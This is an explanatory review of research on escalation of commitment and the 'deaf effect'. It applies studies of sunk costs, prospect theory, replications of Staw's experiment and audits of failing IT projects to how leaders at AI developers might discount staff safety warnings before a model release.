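# Leaders' escalation of commitment and ignored internal warnings at AI developers

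## What escalation of commitment is and how it could affect safety decisions

Escalation of commitment is the tendency to continue or increase investment in a chosen course of action after evidence that it is going badly. The idea entered management research in 1976, when the psychologist Barry Staw found that students playing company executives put more money into a failing division if they had chosen that division themselves. *Escalation of Commitment*, an encyclopedia entry by Kelly and Milkman, also counts time, labour and emotional energy as investment, with examples ranging from a foundering start-up to a marriage.

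California's child support computer system is a typical case. The state's Department of Social Services began the project in 1992 with a $75.5m contract, and it was due to finish in September 1995. Cost overruns and political fights started early, but the state carried on until November 1997, by which time it had spent $100m directly. *Why Software Projects Escalate* (Keil, Mann and Rai, 2000), which recounts the case, gives an estimate of up to $345m for the final cost.

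The head of an AI company may have similar reasons to press on with a model after staff report that it could be dangerous. But nobody appears to have measured escalation in the heads of AI companies, so applying the older research to them is an inference.

### What counts as escalation, and who decides at an AI developer

Researchers disagree about what counts as escalation. Dhanda, Ziano and colleagues (2025), in *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment*, require resources already invested in an initial choice, negative feedback on whether that choice is working, and an opportunity to continue or withdraw. Kelly and Milkman reserve the term for cases in which objective evidence shows that continuing is unwise. Keil and colleagues accept that escalation is sometimes warranted. They also include both projects whose decision maker never learned of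 the trouble because subordinates hid it (the "mum effect") and those whose decision maker knew but ignored it (the "deaf effect"). This wider usage works better for safety decisions because people usually disagree about whether a release was unwise, and a definition that required proof that it was would leave very few cases to examine.

A sunk cost is money, time or effort already spent that cannot be recovered. A leader's personal stake is what they would lose if the project stopped: money, reputation, control, or the belief that they chose well. This stake can include their identity. Sleesman's *When it comes to decisions, breaking up is hard to do* reports several studies in which entrepreneurs held on to failing ventures that they saw as part of themselves. An internal warning is a specific concern about harm that staff raise with someone who has the power to act on it.

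A frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, commits itself in stages. It buys or rents computing capacity, often long in advance. It trains a model on large amounts of text and other data, then trains it further to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests. Staff test the model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with weapons or hacking, sometimes with a third-party evaluator, an outside organisation with access to the model or to the developer's safety practices. They compare the results with the company's safety framework, its published policy on which capabilities require which safeguards. Senior executives then decide whether to release the model, restrict it or hold it back.

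The chief executive usually makes the final decisions inside the company. Testers and safety staff can advise and object. A board of directors can in principle overrule or dismiss the chief executive if it learns of the problem and has the votes, and a government can intervene where the law allows. Employees may also use a model well before the public can, so release is only one of the points at which a warning could matter.

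### Why people carry on

Staw attributed escalation to self-justification. People like to think of themselves as competent, a failing project suggests otherwise, and investing more gives them a chance to be proved right. Keil and colleagues distinguish the wish to justify a decision to oneself from the wish to save face with others. Attention also contributes to escalation. According to Kelly and Milkman, people who have committed to a choice notice the evidence in its favour and give it too much weight, so they may know less about its problems than a bystander would, or think them less serious. A leader in this position can read a safety warning carefully and sincerely find it weak, without ever deciding to ignore it.

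If self-justification is the main cause of escalation, people who made the first decision should reinvest more after failure than people who inherited it (a responsibility effect). Handing the decision to somebody else should then reduce escalation.

The management scholar Glen Whyte objected in 1986 that people can escalate without any such responsibility. He drew on prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of choice under risk, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. Losses weigh more than equal gains, and each further dollar of loss hurts a little less than the last. In *Advances in Prospect Theory* (1992), Tversky and Kahneman estimated this value curve from the choices of 25 graduate students. By their median estimates, a gain of x has the value x^0.88, and a loss of x has the value −2.25 × x^0.88.

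Suppose a firm has spent $100m on a failing project. If it stops, it loses the $100m. If it spends another $100m, it has an even chance of recovering all $200m or none of it. The expected loss is $100m either way. On the curve, stopping has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88, or about −129. Continuing has half the value of a $200m loss, or about −119, so it feels less bad and the leader continues.

If the same leader instead writes off the first $100m and counts from there, stopping has a value of 0. Continuing is an even bet between gaining and losing $100m, which has a value of about −36, so the leader stops. The two versions involve the same money and odds and differ only in the reference point.

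The pull gets stronger once probabilities come in, because people also underweight moderate and high ones. In Tversky and Kahneman's full model a sure loss of $100 is about as unpleasant as a 64% chance of losing $200, a gamble that loses $128 on average. (Students choosing among gambles of a few hundred dollars are thin ground for predicting what a chief executive does with billions. The example shows the direction of the effect and tells us little about its size.)

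Under prospect theory, anyone who still hopes to win back earlier spending will be tempted to gamble, including a successor who had no part in that spending. Arkes and Blumer (1985) reported a similar result in *The Psychology of Sunk Cost*. They asked students to imagine running an airline company that had spent $10m on a plane invisible to radar. With the project 90% complete, a rival brings out a faster and cheaper plane. Of 48 students, 41 would spend the last 10% of the budget. When the company had not yet spent anything, only 10 of 60 would start the project. In a version about some other company, 37 of 58 still wanted to finish the plane. That is a smaller majority than among students who imagined running the company, so personal involvement may add to the effect, but the effect also occurs without it.

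Arkes and Blumer also asked other groups of students to rate the plane's chance of financial success from 0 to 100. Those with money already in the project gave it 41 on average, compared with 34 among those without. The researchers could not tell whether the optimism led to the investing or followed from it. Either way, it would be harder for a person to get a safety concern across, since the listener's estimate of the odds may already have shifted.

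The project in the plane story is nearly finished, and people may simply want to finish things. Kelly and Milkman describe how, near the end of a project, the goal of completing it can displace the goal it was supposed to serve, such as profit. Keil and colleagues surveyed information systems auditors and found that measures from all the theories they tested helped to tell escalated projects from others. The measure of this completion effect did best, correctly classifying over 70% of each kind. The survey shows an association, and some of it may reflect sensible decisions, because when a tenth of the cost remains, a product has to earn back only that tenth to be worth finishing. If the completion effect carries over to AI developers, some of the most informative warnings will arrive when the wish to ship is greatest, because testers can't examine the final model until it is finished.

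Agency theory, which economists use to study people who act on behalf of others, explains escalation without assuming that the manager makes a mistake. A manager (the agent) may know more about a project than the owners (the principals) do, and may suffer personally if it stops. Continuing a failing project is then rational for the manager, even though it is bad for the firm. *Impact of Adverse Selection on Managers Project Evaluation Decisions* (Harrison and Harrell, 1993) found experimental support for this. According to *Escalation Of Commitment In MIS Projects* (Desai and Chulkov, 2009), participants in the experiment were more likely to continue a failing project when they believed that they had private information about its prospects and that ending it would damage their reputation.

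On this account, owners can prevent escalation by removing the manager's private information or private benefit. They can send in an auditor, or pay managers for the quality of their decisions as well as for results. The theory needs some adjustment to fit an AI developer, because a founder with a large shareholding may want much the same thing as the other shareholders, and a fast release may suit them all. The sharper conflict is then between the company and the outsiders a dangerous model could hurt, who have no contract with the founder and no seat on the board.

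### When persistence is reasonable

Some researchers think the word "escalation" is often applied to sensible behaviour. McAfee, Mialon and Mialon (2010), in *Do Sunk Costs Matter?*, argue that responding to sunk costs is rational in many situations. Past spending can provide information about a project's prospects, and a reputation for seeing things through can be valuable. People who have used up their money and time may also not have enough left to start again.

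Uncertainty can also make it rational to continue a project that will probably fail. Suppose that $5m of further work would settle whether the project succeeds, with a one-in-five chance of showing that it is worth $40m. The work is worth $8m on average, so the firm should pay for it, even though it will lose the $5m four times out of five. Economists use the term "real option" for this flexibility to continue or stop after learning more. Desai and Chulkov add that a firm choosing between technologies may do best to try the risky, high-reward ones first, and those will produce more bad news. They doubt that all the escalation that auditors report can be a mistake. Keil and colleagues put the share of information systems projects with some degree of escalation at between 30% and 40%, and it would be surprising if firms were acting irrationally in all of them.

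A laboratory study, *The Effects of Feedback Equivocality On Escalation of Commitment*, gives this view some support. Participants repeatedly allocated money to market a software product. Some received ambiguous feedback at first and others received clear feedback, and then everyone received bad news. Only those who had first received ambiguous feedback increased their allocations. Giving participants a standard for judging the feedback weakened the effect. People who cannot yet tell whether a project is failing have some reason to wait and see, and much of what looks like stubbornness may be this kind of waiting.

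Competition can lead to the same decisions as escalation of commitment. *Are Sunk Costs Fallacies?* accepts that the convincing examples of sunk cost bias come from organisations, but suggests that causes such as competition, rather than psychology, probably drive them. This objection applies strongly to AI developers. A chief executive who releases a model over a tester's protest may be defending a past choice, or may reasonably believe that a delay would lose customers, staff and investors to a less careful rival. Outsiders could not tell which from the release alone.

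Uncertainty can also be a reason to delay. A company can stop spending on a failed product at any time, but once it has published a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), it cannot recall the copies. When test results are unclear and a release would be hard to reverse, waiting preserves the company's ability to change course.

### A worked example

The figures that follow are an illustration and describe no real company. A developer is about to release a model when a tester warns that it could cause serious harm. The firm could delay and fix the problem. Let p be the cut in the probability of harm that the delay would buy, H the size of the harm and D the cost of the delay. The firm should delay if

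p × H > D

With p = 0.05, H = $1,000m and D = $20m, the expected benefit of delaying is $50m and the cost is $20m, so the firm should delay. H has to include the losses of people outside the company. A firm that counted only its own legal liability would use a smaller H and might decide not to delay.

The leader faces another sum. He or she bears only a share s of the harm and pays a personal cost K for backing down, perhaps in reputation or in standing with investors. The leader delays only if

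p × s × H > D + K

With s = 0.5 and K = $10m, the left side is $25m and the right side is $30m, so the leader continues despite having the facts right. This result depends on the leader feeling the whole cost of delay but only half of the harm, which seems plausible where delay hurts the company and the harm falls mostly on strangers. A leader who felt half of each would compare $25m with $20m and would delay.

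Discounting the warning makes things worse. Suppose that, for any of the psychological reasons above, the leader believes delay would cut the probability of harm by only 2.5 percentage points.

| Who decides | Believed p | s | K | Benefit of delay | Cost of delay | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The firm as a whole | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | $50m | $20m | Delay |
| The leader | 0.05 | 0.5 | $10m | $25m | $30m | Continue |
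| The leader, with no personal cost | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0 | $25m | $20m | Delay |
| The leader, discounting the warning | 0.025 | 0.5 | $10m | $12.5m | $30m | Continue |
| The same, with no personal cost | 0.025 | 0.5 | 0 | $12.5m | $20m | Continue |

Removing the personal loss from backing down is enough to change the decision of a leader who accepts the warning's estimate of p, but not of one who has halved it. Below p = 0.02, even a leader who bore the entire harm and lost nothing by backing down would continue with a clear conscience. Changes to pay and reputation cannot alter that decision, so someone else has to judge p, and their judgement has to affect what happens.

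The real values of p and H are very uncertain, so a sincere person can settle on a convenient estimate without noticing, but a leader with a low estimate may also be right.

### How a safety warning differs from the usual bad news

In most escalation experiments, the bad news is a financial loss that the firm making the decision has already suffered. A typical participant reads that the chosen division's profits have been falling for five years. A safety warning concerns harm that may never occur, often to people outside the firm, and it can arrive while the project is commercially successful. It may not count as negative feedback under the definition that Dhanda and colleagues use, unless safety was one of the project's original goals.

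Prospect theory shows that this badly weakens the link between the experiments and AI developers. The theory explains why people gamble when they must choose between a sure loss and a good chance of a bigger one, but the pattern reverses when the chance is small. In Tversky and Kahneman's experiment, 87% of the students' choices were risk-seeking when the probability of loss was at least one half, but 80% were risk-averse when it was one tenth or less. A leader who treated a 5% chance of disaster as the students treated their gambles would, if anything, be too cautious. Tversky and Kahneman add, however, that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or neglect them entirely, so the theory gives no firm prediction for an unlikely catastrophe.

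Other features of safety warnings probably make them easier to dismiss than a financial loss. They tend to be ambiguous, and the laboratory study of feedback linked ambiguity with continued investment. An accurate warning can also seem wrong afterwards. A harm with a 5% probability fails to happen 19 times in 20, so a leader who overrides such warnings will usually look right and may trust the next one less.

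One case in Sleesman's account is closer to the AI setting because the people at risk were not the ones making the decisions. An English hospital continued unsafe practices for more than a decade despite patient complaints, rising mortality and outside investigations, while its staff focused on positive feedback and dismissed evidence of failure. Even in this case, the harm had already begun when patients complained.

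With evidence this indirect, a real case at a technology company needs careful handling, and five questions apply to each.

1. What was the leader's stake? Shares, a public promise, control of the company and a reputation for good judgement all count. Without a stake, the case cannot show its effect.
2. Did a specific warning reach the leader in time? Managers may keep quiet because they are afraid to disagree with a chief executive, and a leader who never heard the concern did not discount it.
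3. Could the leader have stopped? A contract, a board or a shortage of money may already have settled the matter.
4. What did the leader do? Apart from continuing or cancelling, he or she may have delayed the project, narrowed it or added safeguards. Keil and colleagues count redirecting a project as de-escalation, meaning a reduction in the original commitment.
5. What other explanation fits? A rival's launch can lead to the same release as a wounded ego, and so can an honest disagreement about how likely the harm was.

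## Experiments on personal responsibility for a failing decision

In Staw's 1976 experiment, 240 undergraduates at the University of Illinois played a finance executive at a company with two divisions, consumer products and industrial products. Profits in both had been falling for ten years. Some students chose which division should receive an extra $10m for research and development, and others read that another executive had already chosen. Everyone then saw accounts for the next five years. In some versions the funded division had recovered while the other kept declining, and in the rest the reverse had happened. Finally, the students split another $20m between the divisions however they liked.

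Researchers measure escalation by the responsibility effect, which is how much more money a failing division gets from people who made the first choice than from people who inherited the division and saw the same accounts. They use this comparison because nobody can say what the right split of the money would be, since a failing division may need the money more or may waste it.

Students who had picked a division that then failed gave it $13.07m on average, compared with $9.43m from students who had inherited the same failure. When the division succeeded, the averages were $9.18m and $8.35m. Students who had made the choice themselves gave $3.64m more after failure, but only $0.83m more after success. Self-justification predicts this pattern, because people don't need to justify a choice that has turned out well.

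### How well the result has held up

In a 2012 meta-analysis, Sleesman and three colleagues statistically combined the results of many of the studies that followed. According to *Pride before the fall* (Ronay, Oostrom and colleagues, 2017), Sleesman's team described escalation as one of the most robust and costly errors that organisations make, and concluded that a threat to the decision maker's ego was among its strongest drivers. People seem to carry on partly to protect their reputation, which would be a risk for any company whose head is also its public face. But a meta-analysis depends on which studies are published, and direct replications of Staw's experiment have been less successful than the team's conclusion would suggest.

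Dhanda and colleagues ran the closest replication of Staw's experiment. They registered their plan in advance and gave the original materials to 400 people from Amazon's MTurk, a website where people do small paid tasks. The table shows their averages next to Staw's.

| Group | Staw | Dhanda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the division, and it failed | $13.07m | $8.41m |
| Inherited the division, and it failed | $9.43m | $6.99m |
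| Chose the division, and it succeeded | $9.18m | $11.49m |
| Inherited the division, and it succeeded | $8.35m | $9.02m |

As in Staw's 1976 experiment, people who had made the first choice gave their division more money, by 0.41 standard deviations compared with Staw's 0.49. But bad news made people give less, whereas in 1976 it had made them give more. People responsible for a failing choice, who were predicted to escalate most, gave that division well under half of the money. Being responsible for the first choice added $1.42m after failure and $2.47m after success, and the difference could easily be due to chance. People therefore favoured the division they had chosen, but there was no sign that failure strengthened that preference.

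*Escalation of commitment is independent of numeracy and cognitive reflection* (Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, 2021), a Polish replication, found even less effect of responsibility. The 365 people in the analysis put more money into whichever division was doing well, regardless of who had chosen it. The sample was large enough to detect an effect about half the size of Staw's, so chance is unlikely to explain the result. Two changes to the design might matter. The researchers translated the materials into Polish and, unlike Staw, did not ask participants to write down their reasons for the first choice. They left this step out because writing about a choice also helps people remember the details, which could confound the result. That is a fair point, but writing down reasons may be part of what commits people to a choice. A chief executive who has told investors and journalists why a model is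 worth building looks more like Staw's students than like the Polish participants.

Studies had raised doubts long before these replications. Singer and Singer (1986) ran only Staw's most important condition, in which students see their own choice fail, and observed no escalation. Some students cut the failing division's share and others split the money about evenly. The study had no comparison group of students who inherited someone else's failing choice, so it could not measure the effect of responsibility. *Psychological antecedents of escalation behavior* (1996) reports that responsibility and bad outcomes each increased escalation among 257 undergraduates, but that escalation could occur without either.

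Dhanda and colleagues also repeated a later experiment in which people imagine betting a friend $10 that a bus will arrive soon. Some imagine having made the bet themselves, and others taking it over from somebody else. In the original experiment, responsibility had a large effect on people's willingness to continue the bet. Dhanda and colleagues found no such effect with 568 participants.

The responsibility effect looks more secure than Staw's explanation of it, self-justification theory. That theory grew out of research on cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of acting against one's own beliefs, where the effect also looks more secure than the explanation. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) discusses a replication in which people who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's view, but those with more freedom to refuse moved no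 further than those with less. If free choice adds nothing there, it is harder to be confident that a need to defend one's choices drives escalation.

### Reading a warning and marking it down

A leader who has made a bad decision might avoid the evidence against it, or might look at that evidence and think it weak. For years, escalation researchers tended to assume avoidance, mostly because of a single 1987 experiment with 12 people in each condition. In it, people whose own project was failing asked for information about its past rather than its prospects, and the experimenters interpreted this as a search for excuses.

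Schultze, Pfeiffer and Schulz-Hardt (2012), in *Biased Information Processing in the Escalation Paradigm*, noticed that the people with a failing project of their own had most often picked a report on why past research projects had succeeded or failed. Students whom the researchers asked to rate the items found this report clearly more useful than the rest for making a good decision.

A repeat of the experiment used a better test. Students in Göttingen could pick one of four expert opinions, two defending the original investment and two criticising it. Those whose own choice had failed were, if anything, less likely to pick a favourable opinion (39%, compared with 46% of everyone else).

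In the second experiment, the researchers tried hard to provoke avoidance by telling the students who had made the first choice that a photo of them and a description of their decisions would appear in a presentation at a scientific conference. Students could read up to six of twelve expert reports, six for further investment and six against. They read 5.8 on average, almost evenly divided between the two sides, whether or not they had made the failing choice themselves.

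So people with a failing decision to defend did look at the bad news, but they rated the reports in a way that favoured carrying on. In the third experiment, 164 students chose four reports out of eight and rated each from 0 to 10 for credibility, relevance and the expertise of its author. The researchers compared these ratings with those of 20 people who had read the same reports but had no investment to decide on. Students who had inherited the failing division rated the reports much as these outsiders did. Those who had chosen the division shifted their ratings by 0.40 points in favour of carrying on, by rating the encouraging reports higher, the discouraging ones lower, or both. They also reinvested €11.48m of the €20m available, compared with €8.66m for students who had inherited the division.

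Bias in the ratings accounted for part of the extra money. When Schultze and colleagues held the ratings constant statistically, the link between responsibility and reinvestment shrank by about a third (from a standardised coefficient of 0.31 to 0.21). Something else must account for the rest, because the classic experiments found the effect without giving participants any reports to read.

The fourth experiment tested whether the students might have decided to reinvest first and then rated the reports to match. The researchers wrote strong and weak versions of the reports and gave every student two reports for continuing and two against. One weak report attributed a crisis among European exporters to a dollar tied to the Argentine peso, and added that the Mongolian and Tibetan markets had unfortunately not helped. If the students had already made up their minds, the quality of the arguments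 should hardly have affected how much they invested. But a strong case for continuing raised investment from €7.50m to €9.76m, and a strong case against lowered it from €9.65m to €7.73m.

This answers most of the objection, because it shows that arguments affect how much people invest, but it leaves open whether the bias that comes with responsibility does too. The fourth experiment also made it less clear who was biased. Students who had made the first choice again rated the reports as more favourable to continuing than students who had inherited it, but this time their ratings were close to the outsiders', and the inheritors leaned towards stopping. Schultze and colleagues suspect that the problem lies in their baseline, because the outsiders had rated the discouraging reports slightly higher to begin with. Correcting for that would bring the results into line with the third experiment.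 It's also possible that people who inherit a failing decision are too critical of it.

One can infer that the chief executive of an AI developer could read the whole of the testers' report, commission a second opinion and still think the testers a little less competent, and their evidence a little less relevant, than a disinterested reader would. Minutes showing that the leader saw a warning would therefore be weak evidence that the leader judged it fairly, and requiring leaders to read safety reports would not fix the problem.

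However, a shift of 0.40 on an 11-point scale is much smaller than the one in the worked example above, where the leader cut the value of the warning by half. It would change only close decisions. Safety decisions may often be close because the probabilities are so uncertain, but nobody has measured how far a leader's ratings move when the reports concern harm to strangers.

The fourth experiment also offers staff some encouragement, because the researchers found no sign that students who had made the first choice responded less to the quality of the reports than the others did. Replacing a weak case for stopping with a strong one reduced the investment by nearly €2m, close to the €2.3m that responsibility added. A leader defending an earlier decision may discount a good argument but still be influenced by it.

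### Whether liking the project is enough

The comparison between choosers and inheritors is flawed because the two groups can differ in their opinion of the project as well as in their responsibility for it. Someone who picked the consumer division probably did so because they liked it, while someone who inherited it may have preferred the other division all along.

An invented example shows how much this could distort the results. Suppose that, regardless of who made the first decision, everyone who likes the failing division gives it $12m and everyone who doesn't gives it $8m. All the choosers like their division, so they each give $12m. If half of the inheritors like the one they were given, they give $10m on average. An experimenter would see a responsibility effect of $2m even though responsibility had no effect.

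Schulz-Hardt, Thurow-Kröning and Frey (2009) tested this idea in two experiments in *Preference-based escalation*. People who had chosen the failing option favoured it more strongly than people who had inherited it, and those who favoured it put more money into it and stuck with it for longer. Responsibility made no further difference once the researchers took these preferences into account. People who had inherited the option but liked it behaved much like those who had chosen it.

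This account also fits the results in the table better than Staw's does. If people simply prefer what they chose, they should give it more money whether it is doing well or badly, and Dhanda and colleagues found that they did.

Later experiments did find some effect of responsibility. *Exploring the determinants of reinvestment decisions* describes experiments in which either the participant or a computer made the first investment, and the computer chose either at random or by picking the option with the higher expected value. Participants were more likely to keep investing after their own decisions than after the computer's, even when they knew that the computer had chosen well and even after the researchers controlled for which option they had preferred. This tendency cost them money on average. So having made a decision seems to encourage people to keep investing for reasons beyond liking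 the option, although the earlier experiments failed to detect this.

The disagreement has practical consequences. If responsibility is what counts, a company could hand the decision to anyone who had no part in starting the project. If preference counts, the replacement also has to be somebody who was never keen on it. That would be a harder person to find at an AI developer, where the senior staff, the directors and the main investors have mostly joined because they believed in the work. A deputy who had spent two years looking forward to a model could take over the release decision with clean hands and the same opinion. (Experiments on changing the decision maker have had mixed results, and they belong with the other remedies.)

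### Overconfidence and an audience

Ronay and colleagues studied what kind of person escalates, and when. All their participants made the first decision themselves, so the experiments don't measure the effect of responsibility. The researchers measured overconfidence with 24 general knowledge questions, such as how long a hen has to sit on an egg. Participants chose among three answers and stated how sure they were. In the first study they were 57% sure on average and right 46% of the time.

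In that study, 105 students in Amsterdam met in small groups, introduced themselves and learned that they would later have to explain their investment decisions to one another. Each then went off alone to consider a series of €1,000 investments in one company. The first had an expected return of €1,300, the second €1,030 and the third only €860. Average willingness to invest fell from 76% to 27% across the three rounds, so most people reacted sensibly to the figures. Confidence made no difference in the first two rounds. In the third, when going on meant an expected loss, the more confident students were more willing to do it, however much they actually knew. (The groups never met again, and nobody had to explain anything.)

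In the second study, 121 students did a version of Staw's task one at a time and expected no audience. Unlike in the first study, the more confident students were, the less they gave to their failing division. Ronay and colleagues acknowledged that they had predicted the opposite. The result was not statistically significant when they left gender out of the analysis. The task had also changed between the studies, so the lack of an audience may not explain the different results.

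In two further studies, with 108 and 380 participants, the researchers deliberately varied whether others would know about the decision. The pattern appeared again, and concern for reputation helped explain it. In the pooled data from all four studies, overconfident people escalated more when others would know, but overconfidence made no difference in private. The apparent reversal in the second study is therefore best read as no relationship between overconfidence and escalation.

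AI chief executives make their decisions in front of customers, investors and the press, so on this evidence an overconfident one would be at risk of escalating commitment. Selection may make overconfident chief executives more common, since Ronay and colleagues cite research in which overconfident people tended to emerge as leaders of small groups. If reputation drives the effect, a leader should find it easier to delay an unannounced model than one with a public launch date. That is a guess from student data, but researchers could check it against real releases.

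### From students to company heads

The great advantage of these experiments is that they assign responsibility at random, which separates its effect from the effects of other differences between people. Company records cannot fully do this, because the people who start projects differ from the people who inherit them in ability, information, ambition and much else. The disadvantage of the experiments is that the participants are mostly students in their early twenties, the money is usually imaginary, and the project is only a few minutes old.

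People probably take more risks with imaginary money. *The Reciprocal Relationships Between Escalation, Anger, and Confidence in Investment Decisions* reports an experiment with repeated decisions in which 68% of participants never abandoned the failing project, but cautions that this figure may be too high because they were not risking their own money. Sunk costs still affect some people when the stakes are real. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work for a lottery ticket and then offered to swap it for a better one, but 23% kept the old ticket. About a third of the effect came from people's general tendency to overvalue what they own.

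That is a far smaller share than the 41 out of 48 students who said they would finish the outclassed plane in Arkes and Blumer's story. The choices are too different for a strict comparison, since one ticket was plainly better than the other, while a nearly finished plane might have been worth completing. Still, I would not use the proportions in the hypothetical stories to estimate how many executives would carry on.

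Business experience doesn't seem to prevent escalation. Hafenbrädl and Woike (2018), in *Competitive Escalation and Interventions*, studied a version of the dollar auction, a game in which the highest bidder wins a sum of money but the runner-up also has to pay. Each bidder therefore has a reason to go a little higher to avoid losing what they have already bid. Most people, including experienced managers, bid more than €10 for €10. The game resembles a race between AI developers more than Staw's task does, because each side keeps spending partly because the other does, but it doesn't test responsibility for a first decision.

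Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester ran two experiments with innovation managers and found that the effect of past mistakes on later escalation depended on whether the manager had persisted with a bad project or dropped a good one too soon. Chief executives have years of such history, which students in one-off experiments lack. It may include a product that the company held back and a rival then launched with great success.

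It is unclear whether intelligence protects people from escalation. Ronayne and colleagues found that people who stop to check their first intuition were less prone to the sunk cost effect. Białek and colleagues found no link between escalation and either this habit or skill with numbers, but their participants hardly escalated, which would make a link hard to detect.

The experiments offer no evidence that the responsibility effect grows with the stakes, so they don't support assuming a much larger effect in a chief executive, who has far more to lose than a student. The laboratory contrast was admittedly mild. In the third experiment by Schultze and colleagues, students who had made the first choice rated their sense of responsibility for the division at 8.5 out of 10, and those who had inherited it still rated theirs at 7.0. But when the same researchers raised the stakes with the threat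 of a photo at a conference, the choosers invested only €1.44m more than the inheritors, compared with €2.82m in the experiment without the photo. These were different groups of students, so the drop may mean nothing. A founder with billions of dollars in shares also has far more reason than a student to get the decision right.

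## Studies of managers who ignore warnings and staff who withhold them

Participants in escalation experiments read bad news in accounts or reports, but a company leader usually gets it from a person, and can refuse to meet that person or doubt their competence. The term "deaf effect" for this behaviour dates from 1999 and came from interviews with auditors of troubled software projects, at least one of whom had lost a job after giving warnings. *An Examination of the Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting* (Cuellar, 2009) describes three forms of the effect, in which a manager does not hear the report, ignores it or overrules it.

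### What auditors ran into

Sarens and Nuijten (2016), in *What happens when internal auditors experience that managers turn a deaf ear*, collected examples of all three. They interviewed senior internal auditors, who check a company's projects independently of the managers in charge, about 11 information systems projects in the Netherlands, nine at financial firms and two in public transport. In each case the auditor had warned that the project should stop or change course, and the manager had continued anyway.

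Managers who ignored their auditors' warnings gave the auditors little chance to speak. One stopped answering his auditor's calls, but when the auditor asked a colleague to try, the manager picked up within seconds. Another limited meetings with his auditor to ten minutes and sent him to the project team, saying that nobody else had reported a problem.

Managers who ignored a warning let the auditor deliver it but did not take it seriously. Some attacked the auditor's competence, and one said that auditors lacked the knowledge to judge something so complicated. Managers disputed the auditor's credibility in five of the 11 cases.

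Managers who overruled warnings understood them but kept them from having any effect. One auditor had to update his note before it could go to the project's steering committee, which meant collecting new data and interviewing staff again. Two managers never replied to the audit report, so it never gained formal status. A risk director invited the auditor to his office, praised the audit and asked to stay informed. His diary would have suggested that he made time for bad news, but after a while the auditor realised that he was "just talking to a wall".

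Some of these managers had a clear personal stake. One executive's prestige depended on having a large project, and another's subsidiary would close if the project failed. But three of the managers had only recently joined their companies, so they may have had no earlier choice to defend. One of these newcomers was busy rescuing other troubled operations and proving himself in the job. A busy chief executive could miss a warning in the same way, without the self-justification that Staw had in mind.

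All 11 auditors eventually went over the manager's head. Three of the projects then stopped and five changed course, often after someone more senior stepped in. But the auditors chose which cases to describe, and the managers did not give their side, so the interviews are better evidence of how managers ignore warnings than of how often they do.

### Who brings the warning

Experiments can vary the messenger while keeping the warning the same. In *The Deaf Effect Response to Bad News Reporting in Information Systems Projects*, Cuellar, Keil and Johnson (2006) had students play a decision maker who hears from an auditor that a project is in trouble. The researchers made the auditor less credible by describing him as someone who tended to raise false alarms. Students who found the auditor credible thought the warning more relevant, and those who thought it relevant were more willing to pull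 back from the project.

*A Study of the Nature of the Deaf Effect Response* (Cuellar, 2007) used a task that looks more like a decision about releasing an AI model. Each of 105 undergraduates played a project leader who had just learned of serious problems with a system and was under pressure from management to go ahead. They could put the system into use or hold it for further testing. Cuellar varied the messenger's credibility and whether it was the messenger's job to report on the project. Both affected how relevant the warning seemed, which affected the decision.

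Lee, Cuellar and colleagues (2014), in *The Role of a Bad News Reporter in Information Technology Project Escalation*, reported the same pattern for credibility and assigned role, and found that men were more likely than women to ignore a warning. Sarens and Nuijten call the evidence on assigned roles only a partial confirmation. Cuellar later found that people were also more likely to disregard a warning if they thought failure unlikely, overestimated their control over events or saw their surroundings as highly political.

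Leaders often have good reason to judge a warning by who gives it. Somebody with a record of false alarms deserves less attention, and a person whose job is to examine a project probably knows more about it than a casual observer. But leaders decide for themselves who is credible, and people defending an earlier choice tend to rate the evidence against it less favourably. A leader may therefore find someone less credible because that person warned against the leader's choice.

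Nuijten (2012), *Deaf Effect for Risk Warnings*, asked why project owners, the managers who answer for a project, disregard even credible internal auditors. Two experiments in Nuijten, Keil and Commandeur (2016), *Collaborative Partner or Opponent*, suggest that the owner's relationship with the auditor matters. People who saw the auditor as a partner thought the warning more relevant and the risk higher, and were less willing to continue the project, than people who saw the auditor as an opponent.

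The relationship mattered less when the researchers described the outcomes as losses. Prospect theory may explain this, since people trying to escape a loss tend to gamble no matter who is advising them. The relationship mattered more when people felt they had a lot of control over the project. If the same is true of founders who feel in control of their company's research, they may listen mainly to people they consider on their side.

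The wording of these scenarios limits what one can conclude. *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* describes an experiment that adapted a scenario from Nuijten and colleagues. Some participants read that the auditor had a long history of helping project teams. Others read that he had a long history of working against them to expose their failings, and that he was an opponent "not to be trusted". Any participants in the second group who disregarded him were doing what the scenario had told them to do.

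The same experiment varied how strongly top management supported the auditor. *Does the Organization Power through Top Management Support help Internal Auditors* reports that this support had no significant overall effect among the 78 Belgian accounting students who gave usable answers. The support helped an auditor whom the manager saw as an opponent, but may have harmed one whom the manager saw as a partner.

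Partnership between auditors and managers looks less attractive in the Dutch interviews than in the experiments. One auditor had worked at a company where managers treated auditors as partners and easily disregarded their serious concerns. He preferred his current employer, where he was a "policeman" and people could lose their jobs for disregarding an audit. Other auditors had helped with a project day to day, and the managers felt betrayed when those auditors later questioned whether it should continue. One programme manager threatened to ruin an auditor's career.

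Safety staff at an AI developer could face the same problem. A team that spends months helping engineers fix a model may earn their trust, then lose it by recommending against release. Two of the Dutch audit directors had prepared for such moments by discussing real and hypothetical risks with managers. These discussions kept relations friendly, though one director was still waiting for the improvements the manager had promised.

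### Power and advice

The explanations so far mostly concern the manager's opinion of the messenger. Power may also make people discount advice whoever gives it. Four studies by See, Morrison and colleagues tested this in *The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (2011), as did four more by Tost, Gino and Larrick in *Power, competitiveness, and advice taking* (2012).

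In most of the experiments, people estimated something, such as the value of the coins in a jar, and then saw another person's estimate and could revise their own. To create a feeling of power, the researchers asked some participants to write about a time when they had power over someone. Others wrote about a time when they lacked it, or about something neutral such as their recent meals. The weight that people gave to advice is the fraction of the distance they moved towards the adviser's figure:

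weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (adviser's estimate − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means a person kept their own estimate, and 1 means they adopted the adviser's. Two equally well-informed people would usually do best to average their estimates, which gives a weight of 0.5.

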